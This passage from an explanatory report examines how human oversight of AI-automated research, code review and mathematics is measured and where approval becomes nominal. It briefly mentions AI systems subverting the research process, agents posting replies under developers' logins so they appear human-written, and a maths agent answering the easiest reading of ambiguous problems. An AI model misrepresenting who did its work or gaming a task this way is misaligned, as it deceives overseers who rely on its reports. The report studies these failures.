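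METR also disagreed with Anthropic, which had invited its review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models.

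The public therefore now relies on METR's word instead of Anthropic's on the most important points, which is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a favourable result. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so that they can monitor figures such as the automation index. If these evaluators could also rate a sample of the work records that Claude rated, they could test its ratings without publishing the records.

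### Measuring the oversight gap

A paper from March 2026 had already proposed ways to measure what the automation index leaves out. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing AI outputs for errors. They then distinguish three quantities:

- *Oversight demand* is how much oversight the research needs.
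- *Oversight capacity* is how much the organisation could provide, given its experts, their time and their tools.
- *Oversight achieved* is how much it actually provides.

The *oversight gap* is the demand minus the amount achieved. The calculation leaves out capacity because a company with enough experts may still skip reviews to save money or through negligence.

Measured this way, oversight can fall behind even as people do more of it. Suppose a team's experiments need 120 hours of checking a week and people provide 100. Six months later, its agents produce work that needs 300 hours of checking a week, and people provide 150. They check 50% more than before, but the weekly gap has grown from 20 hours to 150.

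Automation could also narrow the gap. If agents take over routine coding, researchers would have more time to check results. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor agents continuously, which human employees would not accept. Better AI systems may make fewer errors, which would reduce the need for oversight.

Chan and colleagues point out, however, that automated researchers could produce more experiments than people can review, and results that are harder to understand. Companies might employ fewer researchers, and those who remain might lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work. A supervisor who has not written training code for two years may have the authority and time to review it, but no longer recognise its mistakes.

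Chan and colleagues don't claim to know which effects will be stronger, and propose 14 metrics to help find out. Several concern human control. Companies could track how researchers divide their time, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and which actions AI systems have permission to take. They could also record incidents in which AI systems subvert the research process, and review how well past oversight worked. Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together because each has weaknesses. For example, there would be reason for serious concern if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while people also found more defects in its work.

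Anthropic's September figures cover part of this list. The automation index measures the extent of automation. The company's estimate that about 6% of its R&D computing power went to safety work in one week of July falls under another proposed metric, the distribution of computing power. The monitoring figures mostly describe capacity. The two metrics that would reveal most about supervision at level 4 are how much time researchers spend checking agents' work and how many errors they miss.

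Time is the easier of the two to measure, and Chan and colleagues consider it among the most feasible metrics for companies to start with. If agents led a quarter of the work in August and researchers spent no more time on checking than in February, either the work needed less checking or it got less than it needed. To find out which, a laboratory would have to re-examine a sample of the results that supervisors had approved and count the errors. Chan and colleagues expect this kind of retrospective to take the most effort of all the oversight metrics they recommend to companies.

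Companies may not want to publish such results, for the reasons McCandlish gives and because a high error rate would embarrass them. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing some of the metrics only with auditors or key government officials. Governments could collect confidential reports on several of them, including AI use in high-stakes decisions, and possibly publish industry-wide totals. Competitors would then learn little about any one laboratory, but the public could not tell which laboratory had the weakest oversight.

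## Software: who wrote the code and who approved it

Programmers have kept detailed histories of their code for decades, and many teams require a second person to approve each change. Software should therefore be the easiest field in which to tell who made an output and who checked it.

### From prompt to merge

Suppose the consultancy wants a program that calculates growth rates for its heat-pump reports, and a developer asks an AI agent to write it. Like most teams, the firm keeps its code in Git, a system that stores every saved version. The program goes through five steps before anyone uses it:

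| Step | What happens | What the record contains about people |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The developer tells the agent what to write | Nothing, unless someone saves the conversation |
| Commit | The developer or the agent saves a set of changes | The names of an author and a committer, which Git takes from the computer's settings |
| Pull request | Someone proposes adding the commits to the shared code | The account that opened it, and any discussion |
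| Approval | Someone with permission accepts the proposal | An account name, a time and any comments |
| Merge | The changes become part of the shared code | The account that merged them, which may be an automated one |

If the agent misplaces a decimal point, so that growth of 1.2% comes out as 12%, a colleague who tests the program on known figures will find the mistake, and her request for a correction will appear in the pull request. But if the program is correct, the pull request will show the same approval whether she tested the program carefully or clicked "approve" after ten seconds.

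Approval without comment is common. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites studies of pull requests that found no comments in 64.7% of cases and little more than "looks good to me" in 18%. Some of those reviewers may have read every line and found nothing to discuss.

An account name doesn't prove that a person was involved. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote a long mathematical proof as code that a computer can check. AI review tools, using their own accounts, started all 6,426 discussions of specific lines of code. Automated agents also wrote 782 replies using developers' login credentials, so the replies appear under the developers' accounts and an outsider would think that people had written them.

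People take part in many reviews of AI-written code. However, according to research summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), they frequently steer the agent instead of independently reviewing what it submitted, and automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent-written pull requests merged with no review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, slightly below the 14% for pull requests written by people. If that count includes automated reviews, the drop does not necessarily mean that people are reading more of the code.

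### What the 75% and the 80% count

In April, Google's chief executive wrote in *Cloud Next ’26* (Pichai, 2026) that 75% of the company's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. He didn't say whether Google counts lines, characters or whole changes, or at what point code becomes "new". "Approved" could mean that a second engineer accepted a pull request, or only that the author accepted an AI suggestion while typing. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reported that human developers had "reviewed" the code, which is a stronger claim than Pichai's.

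Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's code at over 80% as of May 2026. A footnote defines this figure as the share of lines merged to production, meaning the code that runs Anthropic's products and systems, that the company can attribute to Claude. The definition doesn't mention approval. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because its attribution misses some of Claude's lines and the lines not attributed to Claude include code that other software generated automatically.

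Anthropic's leaders had also estimated 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. Both this estimate and the 80% figure can be true. For example, if a firm merges 100,000 lines, 80,000 of them written by AI, and also produces 100,000 lines of experimental scripts, all written by AI, then AI wrote 80% of the merged code and 90% of all the code. Because the choice of what to count can change one company's share by ten points, Google's 75% and Anthropic's 80% don't show which company relies more on AI. Neither figure measures how much of the code anyone read.

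Anthropic uses Amdahl's law to explain its bottleneck in human code review. Under this law, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit its overall pace. If a change used to take eight hours to write and two to review, and AI cuts the writing to one hour, the total falls from ten hours to three, and review grows from a fifth of the time to two-thirds. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If engineers spent no more time on review than before, each line would get an eighth as much review time.

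An automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it can merge. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that such reviews would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The checks in place at the time had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third is an improvement. But to know whether Claude can replace human reviewers, Anthropic would also need to test it on bugs that people did catch.

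*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) presents evidence that people are already reading less of the code. In leading open-source AI projects, developers produced more code while human review comments per line fell. The drop could partly reflect longer or cleaner code that needs fewer comments per line. Statements from laboratory staff are harder to explain that way. The paper quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

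### Co-author lines and sign-offs

Developers can use the commit message to record an AI system's contribution. By convention, a "Co-authored-by" line names an additional author, and coding agents such as Claude Code can add one for themselves. The developer can delete this line, and it doesn't show whether the agent corrected one comment or wrote 2,000 lines of code.

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, record AI help and human responsibility on separate lines. Every contributor must add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel's documentation on AI coding assistants forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only a person can legally certify this. An "Assisted-by" line records AI help and names the tool and model version. The person who submits the code must review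 everything the AI generated, check that it complies with the licence, and take full responsibility for it.

If the growth-rate program were part of the kernel, the sign-off would identify a developer who must answer for the misplaced decimal point, but it would not show that she had checked for such errors. A sign-off certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, which covers where the code came from and whether the contributor may submit it, but not whether anyone read or tested it. The AI rules require a review, but the sign-off line is the same whether or not she did one.

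Kernel developers use another line, "Reviewed-by", to name people who have carried out a technical review and believe the code is ready to include. A reviewer who gives her name carelessly risks her reputation, but the line doesn't show which parts she tested or how long she took.

### Where developers refuse AI autonomy

Rules like the kernel's assume that people want to remain responsible for approving code. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked developers at Microsoft where they would draw the line. The researchers emailed 8,000 of them, received 1,193 responses and kept 448 after exclusions. Participants described in their own words what they wanted AI to do in their work, and what they did not want it to handle. The researchers divided the answers by task, which gave 1,535 task responses, and assigned each to one of five levels:

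- Level 1: AI has no role.
- Level 2: AI makes suggestions, and the developer decides and does the work.
- Level 3: AI does the work, but it takes effect only after the developer approves it.
- Level 4: AI decides and acts, and the developer can veto the result.
- Level 5: AI decides and acts with minimal human involvement.

The coding rules were applied in a fixed order, stopping at the first match. The first rule checked for refusal of all AI help (level 1), followed by suggestions only (level 2), required approval (level 3) and an optional veto (level 4). Answers in which the developer only monitored the AI fell between levels 4 and 5, and those with no human control were at level 5. If a developer wrote, "AI can fix bugs and release the fixes, but I want to approve them first," the answer would be at level 3, because the rule for approval comes before the rules for greater autonomy. About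 8% of answers fell between two levels, and the researchers counted these at the lower level when reporting the overall distribution.

Three AI models from different companies applied the rules, and the majority decided. Two researchers then independently coded the answers of 67 participants. Their agreement with each other and with the models was 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The median answer was level 3. Developers accepted level 3 or lower in 74% of answers, level 4 in 10% and level 5 in 16%. Compared with ordinary development work, they allowed AI less autonomy in design and planning, and even less in mentoring, communication and learning. They allowed more in testing, security and code review, though many still wanted the final say.

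Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. One explained that marking code as approved "puts my name on it and makes me partially responsible for it". But the odds that a developer would give up required approval were 20% higher for each standard deviation increase in how demanding the task was, so the people with the most work to approve may be the most willing to stop approving it.

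These are stated preferences from one company that strongly encourages AI use, and developers may behave differently when a deadline is close. Of 860 otherwise usable respondents, Choudhuri and colleagues dropped 412 because their written answers were empty or contained only filler such as "n/a" or "nope". Someone who answers "nope" when asked what AI should not handle may have no objection, so the exclusions may have made developers look more cautious than they are. The study also does not specify what approval would involve, so a developer who wants to read every line and one who wants a button to click would both be at level 3.

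### Three tiers of oversight

If people can't review all the code, they could focus on the code that might do the most harm. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, June 2026) proposes such a system for banks and other regulated businesses. The system assigns each coding task to one of three tiers based on whether regulators require human oversight of the function, how close the code is to customers, whether the firm can undo a release, and how sensitive the data are.

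| Tier | Typical code | What a person does | Evidence about that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, human in the loop | Rules for approving loans | Approves the approach before the agent writes the code, then authorises its release | Identity, review times, decision and reasons, changes made, signed authorisation |
| 2, human over the loop | A mobile banking screen | Authorises release after the agent has written and tested the code | Identity and signed authorisation |
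| 3, automated with monitoring | Internal logging tools | Steps in if monitoring finds a problem | None, because release is automatic |

In every tier, the firm must also keep the reasons for the classification, a trace of how the agent produced the code, the results of tests and security scans, and monitoring records.

The evidence for tier 1 is much better than an ordinary approval record, because review times and reasons would help an auditor distinguish a careful check from an approval clicked after ten seconds. Kang also recommends tracking how long reviewers take and how often they change the code, to detect fatigue.

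But one rule could reward nominal review. A firm may move a type of task to a less strict tier after at least 20 consecutive releases without problems, if reviewers rejected fewer than 5% of submissions and the compliance team agrees. Reviewers who approve everything unread reject nothing, and that would count as evidence that the code needs less oversight.

The order of the classification rules also creates a gap. Kang intends uncertain cases to go to a stricter tier, but his procedure checks whether code directly serves customers before it checks how certain the classification is. An internal tool whose classification is uncertain therefore goes to tier 1, while a customer-facing tool with the same uncertainty goes to tier 2.

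Nobody has tested the system in production, and Kang had not yet carried out a planned review by practitioners. He estimates that firms would keep about 91% of the speed of unsupervised agents. This assumes that 70% of tasks are in tier 3 at 98% of full speed, 20% in tier 2 at 85%, and 10% in tier 1 at 55%. At the same speeds, a bank with 40% of its tasks in tier 1 and 30% in each of the other tiers would keep about 77%. The estimate therefore depends mainly on the share of a firm's code that is low-risk, which Kang assumed and did not measure.

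### Twice the pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at one software company when output doubled. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

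Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI use may not explain the whole increase. The researchers' main estimate of the gain from AI, based on comparing developers with colleagues in the same months, was 1.46 times.

Review changed more than the merge rate did:

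| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, 11 of them without human review, there were 310 in the later period, about 99 of them without human review. The number of unreviewed pull requests therefore grew about ninefold, although people wrote more comments in total.

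He and colleagues call any review with a human-written comment "substantive". This is a much weaker standard than requiring a real chance of finding errors, since it includes a review that says only "nice work" and excludes an hour of testing without a written comment.

They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. The share that undid earlier changes (reverts) declined slightly. On a hopeful reading, the code was about as good as before, and automated review made up for the missing human review. Some of the evidence supports this. Reviewers did not simply approve AI-written pull requests, which received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than the same author's other pull requests that month, allowing for size. Authors were also no more likely to follow an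 AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

The less hopeful reading is that both rates depend on people noticing problems. If reviewers become more lenient, bad code merges as easily as good code. People don't revert code for bugs they haven't found, and when reverts are counted as a share of pull requests, rapid growth in new pull requests can hide a rise in reverts. The growth-rate program, for example, would report 12% instead of 1.2% without crashing, and nobody would revert it until someone compared its results with the source.

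The flat rates are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all the researchers claim, but weak evidence that less human review did no harm, because defects and maintenance problems can take longer to appear. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories, so other firms may see smaller gains. The slower merging may not occur elsewhere either. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, and suggests that the fastest agent may have received simpler tasks.

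### The Bun port

Bun is a set of tools for running and building programs in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. In 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

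Bun's original code had 535,496 lines. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, 64 Claude agents working in parallel completed the first translation in about two days. None of it compiled into a working program at first, and Claude spent about 12 more hours fixing some 1,600 errors. One engineer supervised the port, which took 11 days and about 50 agent workflows.

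Sumner could not have reviewed all of it in that time. SmartBear, which makes code review software, studied reviews at Cisco in 2006 and advised reviewers to read no more than about 500 lines an hour. At that speed, reading the original 535,496 lines would take 1,071 hours, or 134 eight-hour days. The pull request for the port added over a million lines, which would take more than 2,000 hours, or about a working year. To read them all in eleven days, even without sleep, he would have had to read almost 3,800 lines an hour.

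Sumner says he instead spent most of the 11 days monitoring the workflows, reading their outputs for problems, and telling Claude to change the process when he found any (quoted in Willison, 2026). The port was therefore supervised, and only parts of it were reviewed. Google's phrase "AI-generated and approved by engineers" would still accurately describe all million lines, because an engineer decided to merge them.

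Software did most of the checking. Bun already had a test suite with a million assertions, each checking the program's behaviour in a particular situation. The tests did not depend on the programming language, so they could check whether the new version behaved as the old one was supposed to. AI reviewers instructed to look for faults also examined each commit twice before it was saved.

Tests suit a port especially well because the old program already defines the right behaviour. A team writing a new program has no such reference, and if an agent writes both the program and its tests, it can make the same mistake in each. Even a million assertions cover only the situations that someone thought to test, and passing them doesn't show that people can understand and maintain the new code. The AI reviews could catch some of what the tests missed, but reviewers built on the same model as the author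 may miss the same mistakes it does. Choudhuri and colleagues used models from three companies to classify their survey answers partly for that reason.

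## Research papers and proofs: stating what the AI did

Sumner could test the new version of Bun against the old one, but researchers who announce a new result usually have no such reference. They also claim that nobody found the result before and that particular people deserve credit for it, which few programmers need to do. Readers have to judge correctness, novelty and credit separately, and "We used AI" doesn't help them with any of the three.

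Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website more than 1,200 problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, and marks each as open or solved. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted a proof for problem 333. He believed it was the first time a language model had solved, fully autonomously, an Erdős problem that no person had solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that within hours another user refuted this claim, without having to find a mistake in the proof, by pointing out that Erdős had settled the question himself in a 1977 paper.

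Credit is harder to assign. Barreto's friend Liam Price used ChatGPT to solve problem 1196, about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. According to Nature, the AI's strategy surprised specialists. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify such solutions, so Barreto helps him find mathematicians who can. Price and Barreto are co-authors of the resulting paper, along with Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, and other mathematicians. Price prompted the AI but needed others to check its answer, and the label "AI-assisted" would not describe either role.

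### Autonomy and significance in mathematics

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) proposes two scales for AI-assisted mathematical results, one for autonomy and one for mathematical significance. Feng, Trinh and colleagues developed Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent for mathematical research. One part of Aletheia writes a solution, a second looks for errors and a third revises it. The cycle ends when the second part approves a solution or the agent reaches its attempt limit.

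The autonomy scale has three levels:

- H, primarily human: people produced the core mathematics. Any AI contribution was minor, such as a literature search or a routine proof the authors could have written themselves.
- C, collaboration: people and AI both contributed something essential.
- A, essentially autonomous: AI produced the core mathematics without any essential human intervention.

The significance scale has five:

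| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 0, negligible novelty | Suitable for a mathematics olympiad or an exercise for PhD students |
| 1, minor novelty | New, but too slight for a paper of its own |
| 2, publication grade | Good enough for a reputable peer-reviewed journal |
| 3, major advance | Published in one of the five leading general journals |
| 4, landmark breakthrough | Important for a generation, like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |

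A result gets a letter and a number, such as A1. Level 2 is very wide because Feng, Trinh and colleagues did not want to rank most of what professional mathematicians publish. They warn readers not to conclude from an A2 paper that AI has reached the level of human mathematicians.

The line between H and C depends on what counts as a contribution. If a conversation with an AI leads a mathematician to the key idea, but the AI contributes no mathematics, the result is at level H. This holds even if the research would never have happened without the conversation. The same case would probably be at the highest level of Xexéo's Intent facet.

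Level A also allows more human work than "autonomous" suggests. One of the DeepMind results at A2 is a paper on eigenweights, certain constants in arithmetic geometry. Feng, Trinh and colleagues document it with a "human-AI interaction card", a short table listing who did what, in order. People asked Aletheia for the constants of one family of mathematical groups, then of a second and a third, and each time it returned a fully correct solution. But people chose the problem, and a human author wrote the final paper. The mathematicians involved held that only people should be authors, since only people can be accountable for a paper's contents. The letter A does not show this combination of AI-generated mathematics and largely human text.

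According to the paper, no autonomous result close to level 3 was known when it appeared. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Tim Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge and the Collège de France, wrote that he would have recommended the paper presenting the disproof without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the five leading journals. The disproof would be an A3 result if the model had no essential help and a journal of that rank published it.

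The unit distance paper listed only "OpenAI" as its author, so readers could not tell from the byline which person was accountable for it. They could learn more about the checking from a companion paper, in which nine mathematicians commented under their own names on the proof's correctness and importance.

### The Erdős record

Tao started a public wiki that tracks AI contributions to the Erdős problems and classifies them by whether AI's role was primary or secondary. Primary contributions fall into four groups: AI standalone, AI alongside literature (an earlier solution also exists), AI building on literature, and AI collaborating with humans. Secondary roles include searching the literature and formalising a proof, which means translating it into code that a computer can check.

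Both schemes apply to Problem 1051, which asks whether the sum of a certain kind of rapidly converging series must be irrational. In December 2025, Aletheia solved it from the problem statement alone. Feng, Trinh and colleagues rate the solution A1, because AI did the mathematics but the result was too minor for a research paper. By the wiki's definitions, it counts as AI standalone unless someone finds an earlier solution.

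Mathematicians then generalised the result with help from Aletheia and another Google model. According to the interaction card, they proved a first generalisation and asked the model for a more interesting one. The model produced a broader version, with informal reasons for believing it. The mathematicians broadened it again, proved it rigorously and found examples showing that the result could not be improved. This second result is C2 on the DeepMind scales and belongs under "AI collaborating with humans" on the wiki. Writing only that "AI solved problem 1051" would conflate two results that differ in authorship and importance.

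The wiki has no scale of importance, and the DeepMind scales have no separate category for results that were already in print. If someone found an old solution to problem 1051 tomorrow, the wiki's editors would have to move Aletheia's result to "alongside literature", although nothing about how Aletheia produced it had changed. Feng, Trinh and colleagues accept this uncertainty and call their classification an upper bound on novelty. One problem that Aletheia solved had already been answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware that Erdős had asked the question.

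They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without attribution. They searched the record of Aletheia's reasoning for signs that it had copied known solutions and found none, but the model could still have absorbed a solution during training.

### The answers people threw away

Aletheia did not work only on problem 1051. The researchers gave it 700 problems then marked as open, and it returned 212 answers that its own checker considered potentially correct. Mathematicians could clearly grade 200 of them:

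| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Valid, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

For five of the 13, Aletheia had found a solution in the literature. Four more were rediscoveries of known results. The last four appeared to be new, though two solved only part of a problem.

The A in A1 describes how Aletheia produced one answer but leaves out the work of the mathematicians who rejected the other 187. Initial graders, most of them not experts in the relevant fields, quickly narrowed the pool before specialists examined what remained. Without this sorting, the good answers would have been of little use, because only about one in fifteen was worth having. A statement of autonomy should therefore include the number of attempts and a description of who selected the successes.

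Mathematicians may have reasons to exaggerate AI's role, whereas publishers often prefer to hide it. Feng, Trinh and colleagues observe that mathematicians attract more publicity when they overstate AI's contribution. Outsiders can rarely correct them, because only a handful of people may be able to judge a given result.

Similar claims are common for agents that do research in other fields. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, uses levels from L0, where AI only assists, to L5, open-ended research, which it treats as an aspiration. At L3 an agent carries a project from idea to report, and at L4 its results also determine what it tries next. The survey marks levels that are based only on the developers' claims. It also separates carrying out research from judging it, since an agent can run every experiment in a project without being able to tell whether the project was worth doing.

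### A category for each stage

The Agents4Science conference, held online in October 2025, accepted papers with an AI system as the main author. Its organisers required an AI involvement checklist that divided a project into four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and carrying out the experiments, analysing and interpreting the data, and writing. For each stage, the authors chose one of four categories:

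- A, human-generated: people did at least 95% of the work.
- B, mostly human: people did more than half, with help from AI.
- C, mostly AI: AI did more than half, with help from people.
- D, AI-generated: AI did more than 95%, perhaps after prompts or general guidance from people.

On this checklist, the eigenweights paper would get an A for its question and a D for its proof. The writing would get an A or B, because a person wrote the paper from Aletheia's output. These separate grades are more informative than a single letter for the whole paper. But the letters run in the opposite order from the DeepMind scale, where A means AI did the essential work, so a reader who sees "Level A" needs to know which scheme it comes from.

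The percentages are also less exact than they look. A researcher might spend a minute on the idea that makes an experiment work, while an agent spends two days running it. Measured in hours, AI did almost all the work, but many scientists would give the researcher most of the credit. Checking is also not one of the four stages. Authors could describe the weaknesses they had noticed in the AI, but a paper with four Ds might have had a careful human reader or none.

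### Was each output reviewed?

A newer checklist requires authors to describe the checking. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, attach a completed copy to their study of how ten language models rate the feelings that come with winning or losing money. The ten models took the place of human participants, and Claude helped draft and edit the code and manuscript.

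Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published the GUIDE-LLM checklist in July 2026, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. They asked 68 experts to rate possible items, then asked 80 experts to vote on a revised list, and kept the 14 items that more than two-thirds voted to include. The checklist is for studies that use language models as an integral part of the research. Authors who used a model only to polish their prose don't need to complete it.

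Item A.2, on the degree of automation, requires authors to state whether a person reviewed, edited or approved each output, or whether the outputs were used automatically without supervision. They must also state who provided the oversight, for example a student assistant or an expert.

Marks and Vollberg describe human involvement separately for each use of AI. Scripts collected the ten models' responses and extracted the ratings, and nobody edited the responses. The first author oversaw the code. They state that all of Claude's code and text used in the project was "reviewed and approved by the authors".

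According to the answer under item E.1, on human validation, the first author checked Claude's work alone, with no second, independent reviewer. He read and approved all the code and text, and "where needed" compared the code's results with what he expected. This answer is more useful than the first because it identifies who checked and how. A journal that asked only the first question would have received a true answer from which a reader could conclude that both authors had checked the work.

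Another answer concerns the first author's competence to review the code. Claude, which had written the code, also helped him understand it and check it against the manuscript. This may have improved his review, since an explanation can help a reader find a mistake. But if Claude was wrong about what a line of code did, its explanation could repeat the error. Few authors disclose this much about how they reviewed AI-written code, and the disclosure helps readers judge the review.

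An error in the study also shows why such a record is useful. The software that extracted ratings from chat models took the last number in each response. Grok 4.3 sometimes gave its rating before explaining it, so the software recorded a number from the explanation instead. The first author had watched the responses arrive and spot-checked the saved data, but a later automated audit of the stored responses, including about 93,000 ratings, identified the errors. He then checked every corrected value. The audit was possible only because the researchers had kept the original responses alongside the extracted numbers.

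Feuerriegel and colleagues cannot ensure that authors answer truthfully, and their items do not show who had the central idea or whether it was new. These limitations matter less for a study like this one, where the main risk is a wrong number in the data, than for a solution to an Erdős problem.

### What a formal proof guarantees

Mathematicians can write proofs that a computer can check, an option most other researchers lack. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many of them come with proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing such machine-checkable proofs.

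In Lean, a person or an AI writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results already proved. If the kernel works correctly and Lean's basic axioms are sound, a proof that passes with no gaps or added assumptions guarantees that the theorem as written in Lean is true. Readers can then accept that theorem without trusting the author or understanding the proof.

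This is valuable because AI can produce proofs faster than people can read them. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical training now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that AI wrote and checked, and that no human has read or will read. Price gives a chatbot's solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot and asks it to find mistakes. That can improve a proof, but the second copy may miss the same mistakes, as with Bun's AI reviewers. After Price and Barreto found a solution to problem 728 with GPT-5.2 Pro, Barreto used Aristotle, an AI tool from the company Harmonic, to formally verify the proof.

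Expert review can also leave doubt about a proof. First Proof, a February 2026 test of AI systems, consisted of ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but whose solutions they had not yet published. Aletheia gave answers to six. For one of these, five of seven experts considered the solution correct. A formal proof would have settled whether the argument was valid.

But a person still has to check that the formal theorem is the one the paper claims. Suppose someone sets out to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, a famous open problem. The Lean statement should be that for every number *n*, there are two primes larger than *n* that differ by 2. If the author forgets "larger than *n*", the primes 3 and 5 are enough to prove the statement for every *n*. Lean would correctly accept this proof, and the author could wrongly claim to have solved the open problem.

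Aletheia's 50 valid answers to unintended questions were errors of this kind in ordinary language. Feng, Trinh and colleagues found that when a question was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to choose the reading that was easiest to answer. Lean would accept a correct formal version of each of those answers. Checking the statement takes much less reading than checking a 200-page proof, but the checker must know both Lean and the field. The checker must also read the definitions, because an error in one can change the theorem without changing its wording.

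A formal proof also does not establish novelty or credit. Lean would accept a correct proof of problem 333 whether or not Erdős had published a solution in 1977. Feng, Trinh and colleagues make the same point about attribution, which they regard as the human authors' responsibility.

According to The Next Web, OpenAI acknowledges that the manuscripts without formal proofs could contain errors, so they are best treated as unrefereed claims until a specialist has checked them. Approval by another AI is not enough, since Aletheia's checker passed all 137 of the flawed Erdős answers. That figure comes from a November 2025 model and is weak evidence of how many of OpenAI's manuscripts are wrong. For the formalised manuscripts, the most useful addition would be the name of whoever compared the Lean statement with the paper's claim.

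### The enzyme dispute

A mathematician can search the literature to check whether a proof is new, but much scientific work remains unpublished for years. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. The New York Times then published a Copenhagen research group's account in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The group says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

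The two accounts do not directly contradict each other. Claude may have helped with the discovery, and the group may have done much of the work before Claude was involved. Anthropic's claim is about what Claude contributed, while the group's account starts four years earlier and includes what people gave Claude to work with.

The discovery's level on a scale like DeepMind's depends on what the group's findings contained. If they already included the essential insight and Claude only confirmed it or filled in routine steps, the result would be level H. If Claude found something essential that the group had missed, the result would be level C. Level A would be hard to defend if the group's findings were necessary for the result, even if nobody intervened after Claude received them.

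An interaction card would help only if it included the contents of the prompts. "Researchers asked Claude about an enzyme system" could describe a one-line question or a prompt containing four years of laboratory results. For results at levels C and A, Feng, Trinh and colleagues suggest publishing at least the most important prompts and outputs in full. Readers would also need the Copenhagen group's dated laboratory records, because a conversation with Claude shows what the researchers told Claude but not when they learned it.

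## Why required reviews become nominal

Laws, publishers and companies often require a person to review AI output, but the requirement alone does not give the reviewer the competence, information, time and authority a substantive review needs. Most of the evidence on how reviews fail comes from medicine, where researchers can plant errors in AI output and count how many doctors catch.

### Twenty doctors and four planted errors

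Many patients can write to their doctors through an online portal, and AI now drafts some of the replies. Biro and colleagues (2025), writing in *npj Digital Medicine*, simulated this work to see whether doctors would notice faulty drafts. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they asked 20 practising primary-care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit 18 AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained a serious error:

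- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

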